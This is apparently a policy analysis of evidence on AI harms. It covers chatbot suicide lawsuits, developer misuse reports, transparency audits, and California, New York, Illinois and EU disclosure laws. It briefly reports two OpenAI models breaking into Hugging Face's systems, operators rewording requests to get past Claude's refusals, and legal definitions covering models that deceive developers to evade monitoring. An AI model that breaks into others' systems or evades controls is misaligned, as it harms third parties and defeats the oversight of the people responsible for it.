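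No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT was responsible for Adam Raine's death. The families' cases were still in progress on December 1, when KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Rulings so far have mostly been procedural. In April, for example, a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths because, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge thought the state cases would not resolve every claim.

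Chat logs make these cases unusually detailed. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A log can establish what a chatbot wrote and when, but not what Mathias would have done without it, which a court will have to judge from other evidence about his life.

The number of lawsuits is even less informative about ChatGPT's overall effect. Suppose that its 1.2 billion weekly users die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year. Then about 108,000 users would die this way each year, or more than 2,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no influence on anyone. Many of them would have discussed their troubles with it, since people discuss almost everything with it. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 1,080 more or fewer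 deaths a year, and a few dozen lawsuits could not show which. The suits are still important because courts consider what happened to one person and can order a company to hand over records that researchers never see.

### What developers report about misuse

Developers also publish cases of deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven categories are cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that one of the cases was a system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards.

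Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical. The report therefore doesn't show whether fraud is more common than surveillance, or whether either is increasing. Another of the company's studies comes closer to a count, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But that number includes only users Anthropic caught, so better detection would raise it even if misuse were falling.

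For cyberattacks, Anthropic tries to judge "uplift", or how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. Some attacks clearly did damage, such as one group's theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. How much of that damage to attribute to Claude is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what the group would have done without it.

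Claude also refused some requests. A Russian-speaking user wanted help naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user attributed the accusations to anonymous sources. In Malaysia, an operator reworded requests that Claude had refused and kept building. So refusals can block particular acts without ending an operation, which is why Anthropic also bans accounts.

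### Why influence operations reach few people

The September report describes nine influence operations, and Anthropic rates their reach on the Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and Category Six is the highest. The table lists five of the operations.

| Operation | Some of what it produced | Category and known reach |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency working for unknown clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two: little engagement from real people |
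| Istanbul firm selling an election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two: no sign of spread to real communities |
| One person in Bangladesh supporting a party out of power | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three: videos on several platforms, but no evidence of a wider audience |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts in several languages | Three: shared by sympathetic channels |
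| Russian-run media operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for a local radio station | Four: broadcast daily and carried by local news outlets |

These results look very different from the persuasion trials, in which a single conversation with an AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points out of 100. The main reason is that propagandists, unlike researchers who pay participants, have to find an audience, and new accounts start with no followers. In the French agency's network, more than 250 fake accounts commented on posts linked to its own fake news sites, so much of the visible activity came from the operation itself.

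The format also matters, because most of these operations used AI to write articles, headlines and short posts, which can't respond to a doubtful reader as the AI in the trials did. Some operators may not have been trying very hard to persuade anyone. A firm that sells influence has to satisfy its client, and a high view count may be enough for that. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many artificial views a post would get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million.

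One post in the report shows the importance of reach. A former editor of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles, and one resulting Telegram post had about 2,000 views. Even on the very generous assumption that every view came from a different Moldovan and that each shifted by the full 13 points, average opinion across a population of about 2.4 million would move by 2,000 × 13/2,400,000, or 0.01 points. Other versions of the story appeared on larger outlets, so its total effect could have been greater, but no plausible improvement in the writing would matter as much as a bigger audience.

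Established media already have an audience, so cheaper text helps a broadcaster with a million listeners far more than it helps one man with 29 Claude accounts, like the Bangladeshi operator. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state outlets distributed the material on radio and television. Musser's calculation that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write is therefore compatible with most of these campaigns achieving little.

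This evidence is only partly reassuring. Anthropic sees campaigns while people are still preparing them. It stopped several before they could build an audience, but it loses sight of the rest once they go live. Its report would also miss a campaign that succeeded using another company's model. Some operations also do harm without a large audience. In one case, Iranian operators copied a real activist's account and used it to talk with his contacts inside Iran. Only a few contacts may have replied, but they risked far more than a change of opinion, and the approach was much closer to the one-to-one conversations that worked in the trials.

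### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Models can also cause incidents without a malicious user. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public found out because OpenAI announced it (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

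OpenAI deserves some credit for the announcement, since US law has no general duty to disclose such events. But a company can report only what it has noticed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names five AI companies as defendants, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the intrusion. Outside researchers have since reported other incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic has disclosed some involving Claude. The number of known incidents rose quickly once people started looking, so the earlier lack of reports was weak evidence that no incidents had occurred.

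### Which cases come to light

A developer that finds misuse can choose whether to publish it. Publishing helps governments and other developers recognise the people responsible, and it shows that the company monitors for misuse. But customers also learn that criminals use the product. Anthropic's report may therefore make Claude look more prone to misuse than a rival whose developer publishes nothing. Even a developer willing to publish sees only part of many operations. Claude could not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator probably took his 1,500 image prompts to another company's model. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

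Harm to individuals becomes known only if someone recognises the cause. An invented citation in a court filing is easy to trace because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look it up. A rejected job applicant usually has no way of knowing that a model ranked someone else's CV higher. When a patient sees a doctor too late because a chatbot was reassuring, the cause also goes unrecognised unless somebody thinks to ask.

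Differences in how often harms are noticed and reported can badly distort comparisons between them. Suppose that models cause 10,000 invented citations and 10,000 unfair rejections of applicants in a year. If courts or opponents notice half of the citations and judges write about half of those, 2,500 cases enter the database. If 2% of the rejected applicants find out what happened and half of them complain publicly, only 100 cases do. A reader comparing the two counts would conclude that invented citations were 25 times as common.

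Misuse of open-weight models is the hardest to track. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no account to ban and no conversations to sample. A fall in the number of accounts Anthropic bans could therefore mean that fewer people are misusing AI, or that the more careful misusers have moved to a model nobody monitors, as Musser's calculation suggests they would.

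## Audits of what developers disclose

Each kind of evidence discussed so far has gaps that only developers can fill. To find out how common these gaps are, researchers have compared what many developers publish with a fixed list of items. One audit covers social impacts across 186 model releases, a second has scored companies on 100 questions since 2023, and a third tracks what developers publish after release. All three score only disclosure. The auditors did not check whether developers' statements were true or whether developers behaved well.

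### Seven kinds of impact, scored from 0 to 3

Reuel and colleagues gathered what developers had published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, along with 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They looked for evaluations in the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues had proposed for base systems, and left out society-level effects, such as lost jobs, because those depend on how people use a model.

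The scores measure how much detail a reader gets. These invented sentences about bias would earn each score:

- **0:** "We care deeply about fairness."
- **1:** "We tested the model for gender bias."
- **2:** "The model chose the stereotyped answer 12% of the time on a standard bias test."
- **3:** "We asked the model 2,000 questions in English about 40 occupations. It chose the stereotyped answer 12% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Our questions and code are online. We did not test other languages, where the bias may be worse."

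A score of 3 doesn't mean a model is fair. The score would be the same if the model in the last example had chosen the stereotype 90% of the time. A developer that ran the best test in the industry but kept the results private would get 0.

The table shows the share of release reports that scored at least 1 in each category, and the number of third-party results the researchers found. A study of five models counts as five results.

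| Category | Example | Release reports with anything on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Which jobs a model associates with men | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | Lower accuracy in some languages | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs and emissions | Electricity used in training | 41% | 154 |
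| Privacy and data protection | Personal details repeated from the training text | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | The price of the computing | 46% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data | 8% | 0 |

Half of the release reports had nothing on sensitive content, the subject they covered most often. The 41% for the environment reflects a lenient standard, because naming the type of chip was enough for a score of 1. Reuel and colleagues would have given a 0 to any document in which a developer stated that it had not done an evaluation, but they never found one, because developers who had not tested for something didn't mention it.

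### How much of the gap is real

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64, which seems to show that third parties evaluate models far more thoroughly. The 0.77 includes evaluations that developers published after release. Release reports alone average about 0.56, based on the paper's quarterly figures weighted by the number of models.

Most of the difference comes from how the researchers found their sources. They scored every release report in all seven categories, so a developer that didn't mention privacy got a 0 in that category. They found third-party work by searching for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" bias, so a university that had never studied bias was absent from the data rather than scored 0.

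A fairer comparison looks only at cases where the developer wrote something. The 186 release reports received 186 × 7, or 1,302, scores, and 873 of them were 0. The other 429 averaged

0.56 × 1,302/429 ≈ 1.7

Developers' later publications, which like third-party evaluations could be counted only if they existed, average about 2 points. Comparing third parties with these publications shrinks the gap from about 2.1 points to less than one. Third parties still provide more detail, partly because the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers from the literature search, and peer reviewers usually insist on a description of the methods. The paper's statistical model adjusts for the developer, its country and the year, but these adjustments don't remove the effect of how the search selected papers.

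The individual scores seem fairly reliable. Two people independently scored 390 items and gave the same score to 85% of them. Some of the paper's many co-authors had worked on models or evaluations that it covers. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to all the models and evaluations.

The empty cell for moderation labour may understate what outsiders know, because the researchers searched for evaluations of models. A newspaper investigation of what data workers earn would not have qualified. Outsiders still can't find out how many people a developer hired, in which countries and for which tasks, unless somebody tells them.

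### Whether release reports are getting worse

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias and the environment has declined. Their average for all categories fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, the last they covered.

Quarterly averages depend heavily on which developers release models that quarter. The last quarter includes only 11 models, so if eight of the reports had stayed at 0.28, three reports averaging 1.7 could have produced the whole rise. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, while the average for the environment fell from 0.27 to 0.18. The evidence of a decline is therefore much stronger for the environment than for bias.

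Comparing one developer's releases over time avoids this problem. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with its early OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned bias only vaguely with its latest release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Google still had the highest average score of any developer with more than one release, at 1.30. xAI scored 0 in every category.

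Developers disclose some information late. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model, when many customers had already chosen it.

### A hundred questions for each company

The best-known audit of AI companies is a yearly index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth a point. Of these, 34 covered the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, 30 covered the model itself and its release, and 36 covered its use and the company's policies. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing how much electricity it used for the final training run.

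Two researchers judged each of the 1,300 answers and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then see their scores and supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points. The index thus leads some companies to publish information they otherwise would not have, but companies also gain points by making the effort to take part. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the gap exists partly because only the companies can reveal unpublished facts and partly because secretive companies don't volunteer.

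Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. The average was 41, but the ten companies below the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged just under 30. OpenAI scored 35, Google 41 and Anthropic 46.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so at no greater risk. IBM put the total cost of the model it described at about $10 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading system. A company that has spent that much has more to lose if a rival learns how it built its model.

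### Why the average fell by 17 points

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025 (the paper's abstract truncates 40.69 to 40). The 2025 score is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers changed most of the questions. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Many were also harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point for loosely describing its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

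The companies changed too. The researchers scored nine of them in both years, with these results:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025, in points |
|---|---|
| IBM | +31 |
| Writer | +16 |
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | A fall of less than 10 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

These changes average out to a fall of five or six points, so most of the 17-point drop came from scoring different companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the nine returning companies averaged 49.

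Part of the remaining fall is due to lower participation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% in 2024. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its main model also changed from one anyone could download to one it kept private.

The clearest evidence of a real decline in disclosure is that some companies stopped publishing facts they used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the energy use and emissions of training. These cases don't depend on how the audit questions were worded, but they are too few to measure the trend across the industry, and some companies disclosed more than before.

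### What the index reveals about usage and impact

Companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, but 69% for their acceptable use policies, which customers need to see anyway. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four. In this edition, a company could often get a point by explaining that it lacked some information and naming the organisation that had it. IBM and Writer sell models to businesses that run them in their own products, and both disclosed that these customers don't report how heavily they use the models. A full score can therefore mean that a company was honest about what it didn't know. That honesty deserves some credit, but readers learn less about how people use Writer's model than the score suggests.

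The index also uses "impact" in an unusual sense. Six of its seven impact questions are about products and customers, such as how many people use a company's own products each month and which governments have bought the model. The seventh is about consequences, but only beneficial ones. Separate questions cover how a company reports incidents. A company could answer all of these questions fully without disclosing whether its chatbot had increased loneliness or caused job losses.

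### What developers publish after release

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) comes closest to examining consequences. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, so it has ties to some of the organisations it assesses. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote the report using over 150 published sources from or about 13 organisations. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), they divided four documentation practices into 19 processes and assessed how far the organisations had adopted them. Nine of the 13 organisations also appear in the 2025 index, but xAI does not appear in this report.

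Tanjaya and Pratt had defined the practices a year earlier in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, with input from more than 30 people and organisations. The table gives an example of each practice and the ratings for 2025 to 2026. "Leaders" are the organisations furthest ahead on a practice.

| Practice | Example | Progress by leaders | Progress by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Use by country, industry and purpose | Significant | "Limited" in one table, "moderate" in another |
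| Enable and share research on effects on society | Indicators of effects on jobs and the environment | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Safety incidents and what the developer did about them | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | What users complain about and how the developer responds | Moderate | Moderate |

The written findings are more useful than these ratings, which are harder to interpret than a score out of 100. The ratings describe progress, so an organisation that published nothing in 2025 and a little in 2026 could have progressed more than one that already published a lot. The leaders are also bound to look better than the rest, since they were chosen for being ahead.

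The main gap in developers' disclosures is how common harms and serious incidents are, even though the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Developers have warned about risks to entry-level workers, for example, but have not published research on the abuse of workers or where they find their labour. They report cases of child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. They also collect feedback about security flaws more eagerly than about other kinds of safety.

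Partnership on AI concludes that developers who run their own services can study how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Annamalai and colleagues, who found weaknesses in the protections of Anthropic's system, would probably qualify this conclusion. Partnership on AI is less optimistic about downloadable models, because the guidance for reporting on their effects has proved hard to follow.

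### Where the audits agree

The finding of "significant" progress on usage is compatible with the index, in which companies earned an average of only a quarter of the points for usage data. The finding describes the leaders, while the index figure covers all 13 companies. Anthropic earned 60% of the points, while six of the others earned none. OpenAI earned 20% for its o3 model, which it released before publishing its large study of ChatGPT's users in September 2025.

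All three audits found that developers report environmental impact poorly. Release reports cover it less than they did in 2022, ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training, and Partnership on AI found that developers who do publish figures calculate them in different ways. Developers also often leave out the treatment of data workers. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned it, and Partnership on AI found no published research on abuse.

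The findings overlap less on harm to users, because Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society and the index barely covers them. Partnership on AI is the main source for the claim that nobody outside the companies knows how common harms are. The claim is plausible because developers have published few counts of harm, but it is based on one small team's search of public documents.

The audits draw on many of the same documents, so they are not independent even when their findings agree. They also all missed whatever developers share only with regulators or customers. For example, a bank that buys a model may receive test results that no auditor has seen.

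### The reasons people give for silence

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people for 45 to 90 minutes each in the autumn of 2025. Five worked for companies and the others for non-profits, universities and a civil society organisation; seven were in the United States. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and showed them charts of the gaps before asking for explanations. Speaking anonymously, the interviewees named motives that no company would put in a system card, but the sample was too small and selective to show how common those motives are.

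One person who worked on model design at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

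A university researcher said that toxic language gets more attention than bias because companies already treat offensive output as a risk to their reputation, so someone is responsible for it. Bias and unequal performance, the researcher said, fit less neatly into companies' systems for managing risk. The figures for release reports are consistent with this explanation, since half the reports included something on sensitive content and only a third included something on bias.

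Other interviewees described practical obstacles. They said that designing a new evaluation takes a lot of time, that non-profits lack the staff, and that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, which developers need to estimate emissions.

Companies gave Wan and colleagues written reasons for not disclosing more. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property in its responses to 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued that computing figures could help competitors reconstruct its methods, that details of training data could help someone poison that data, and that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. Among the companies that declined to take part, one said it was too busy and another said that such transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses. The last reason is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers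 all sell to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks.

The difference between the written and spoken reasons could mean that companies cite trade secrets to avoid embarrassment, but it could also reflect the different questions they were asked. Many of the index's questions concern training data and computing, where disclosure really could help rivals. The interviews concerned social impacts, and competitors would learn little from a result such as a bias score.

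### Missing methods and weak incentives

The remedy for missing disclosure depends on whether the developer can't measure something or would rather not publish it. One useful test is whether any developer has already reported it. By this test, the gap in environmental reporting is mostly a matter of incentives. Release reports from the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 out of 3 on the subject, and developers can still measure electricity use. Google is right that the industry has no common method, but that is a reason to explain how a figure was calculated, as Google did for Gemini prompts, not to publish nothing.

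Methods for evaluating bias exist, since outsiders produced 465 results, but one interviewee argued that bias depends so much on context that there are no real evaluations for it. Stanford HAI likewise reports that the standardised data needed to track fairness and privacy over time don't exist, and that improving privacy can make a model less fair. A developer could reasonably distrust the available tests, but it could still publish a result with that warning, as OpenAI did in 2020.

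Reuel and colleagues attribute developers' silence on privacy and data workers to a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is partly convincing for privacy, because nobody can try every prompt that might make a model reveal a phone number, although outsiders have published 162 results. It seems too generous for data workers. The psychological harm of reading violent material all day is hard to measure, but wages and locations are ordinary business records. If a contractor employs the workers, the developer can name the contractor and ask it for those records. More likely, developers are silent because a company gains nothing by publishing low wages and few customers ask about them.

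Omitting the methods matters most when a developer reports how common a harm is, because false positives alone could make a figure like OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations far too high. Some useful figures don't require an estimate of prevalence. Developers already count child sexual abuse material, and a company that bans accounts for fraud knows how many it banned, even if it doesn't know how many fraudsters it missed.

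## What laws and official reporting schemes require

The audits measured what developers chose to publish. Since 2025, the EU and three American states have made some disclosure compulsory. But the required reports often go to a government office that keeps the information confidential.

### Who has to publish what in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. That threshold is over 300 times the roughly 3.1 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

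SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But the developer writes the framework itself, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for it.

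Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card that includes all this counts as a transparency report, so companies that already published detailed cards had little to change.

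"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. There must be a risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act resembling a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The lawsuits over suicides concern separate conversations with separate people, so even hundreds of such deaths would fall outside this definition.

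Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only California's officials see

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

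Reports of "critical safety incidents" are exempt too. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
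- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can therefore qualify only if the model deceived its developer. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the intrusion by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

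The first official figures on incidents are due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin producing a yearly report with anonymised totals. Readers won't be able to tell from these totals whether the incidents all happened at one company or at several.

SB 53 does not require an independent auditor to check what companies submit. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no such fine for breaching their duties. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who studied how a chatbot affects teenagers would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

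### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma about evidence. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, but serious harm may occur if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving officials some power to verify their claims. The resulting information is supposed to help legislators write better laws later.

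So far the law has improved trust more than verification. Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step, but they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider some basic questions still open, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Their report benefits from inside knowledge, although several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

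OpenAI, a regulated company, has also asked for a stronger law. In August 2026 it said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would be a bigger change than more disclosure, since each company currently sets its own standards.

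### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical, but the wording differs slightly. A developer in California must describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while one in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each. A vague framework might therefore be easier to defend in California.

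New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, while California allows 15 days after discovery. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the reports. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" every two years that covers their owners, addresses and contacts, but not their models. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

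The New York office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. It could try to require, for example, a yearly count of users who show signs of a mental health crisis. But new requirements must be consistent with the law's purpose. The legislature's findings concentrate on catastrophic risk, so a developer would have a good argument against such a rule.

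The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the only one of the three laws to require an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

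The audit covers whether the company complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but not whether its models are safe. A company with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. Even so, an outsider would have read the documents behind the public summaries, and neither California nor New York requires such a review.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. This brings the law a little closer to structured disclosure, because software could collect every developer's summaries. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or which units to use, so the summaries may still not be comparable. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must publish a framework and undergo audits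 starting in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

The three laws are similar partly because they all resemble what companies were already doing. The California Legislature noted in its findings that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends this approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that the laws also copied the corporate frameworks' focus on catastrophic risk.

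A single incident could require reports to all three states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because its office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", while California's law mentions only federal and state bodies.

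### What the EU requires of all general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, images or video. GPT-3 would narrowly qualify. The rules apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

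Developers have to document their models, and most leading developers do so under a voluntary code of practice. The code's standard form covers the model's size and architecture, its intended uses, the origin of its training data, measures to detect bias in that data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The form states who is entitled to each item. Firms that build products on the model, such as the maker of a medical app, receive what they need to use it properly. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain the rest on request.

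In the energy field, developers must give a figure in megawatt-hours and explain how they measured or estimated it. The AI Office can now demand this information for new models offered in the EU, but the code only encourages developers to make it public.

Developers must, however, publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the Commission. The summary lists the main public datasets, the names of the programs that collected web pages, and the most heavily used tenth of the websites they collected from. It also shows whether the developer used licensed data, its own users' data or text generated by other models. Developers report amounts only in broad bands. One band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models could be in the same band even if one was trained on thousands of times as much text as the other. A separate California law requires developers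 to post documentation about their training data.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the code, it also sends the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider others, such as risks to public mental health, the environment and economic security.

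The AI Office will probably know more about a model than California's officials do, but the European public won't necessarily see more. Under the EU's code of practice, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments in every case.

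The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment, if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The code's deadlines depend on the harm:

| Serious incident | Time to report after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
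| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide in France, its developer might have to inform the AI Office within ten days of learning about it. In California, the same death would not normally count as a critical safety incident. But the European duty depends on the developer accepting that its model was involved, and OpenAI disputes this in the Raine case.

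### The first European enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. On August 24 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply.

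The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for firms that build on other companies' models. These could matter as much as the formal requests, because employees and customers might notice omissions in a developer's documentation that an official couldn't easily detect by reading it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include ignoring a request for information and giving a misleading answer. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. California could fine the same company $1 million per violation.

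### Voluntary schemes and bills

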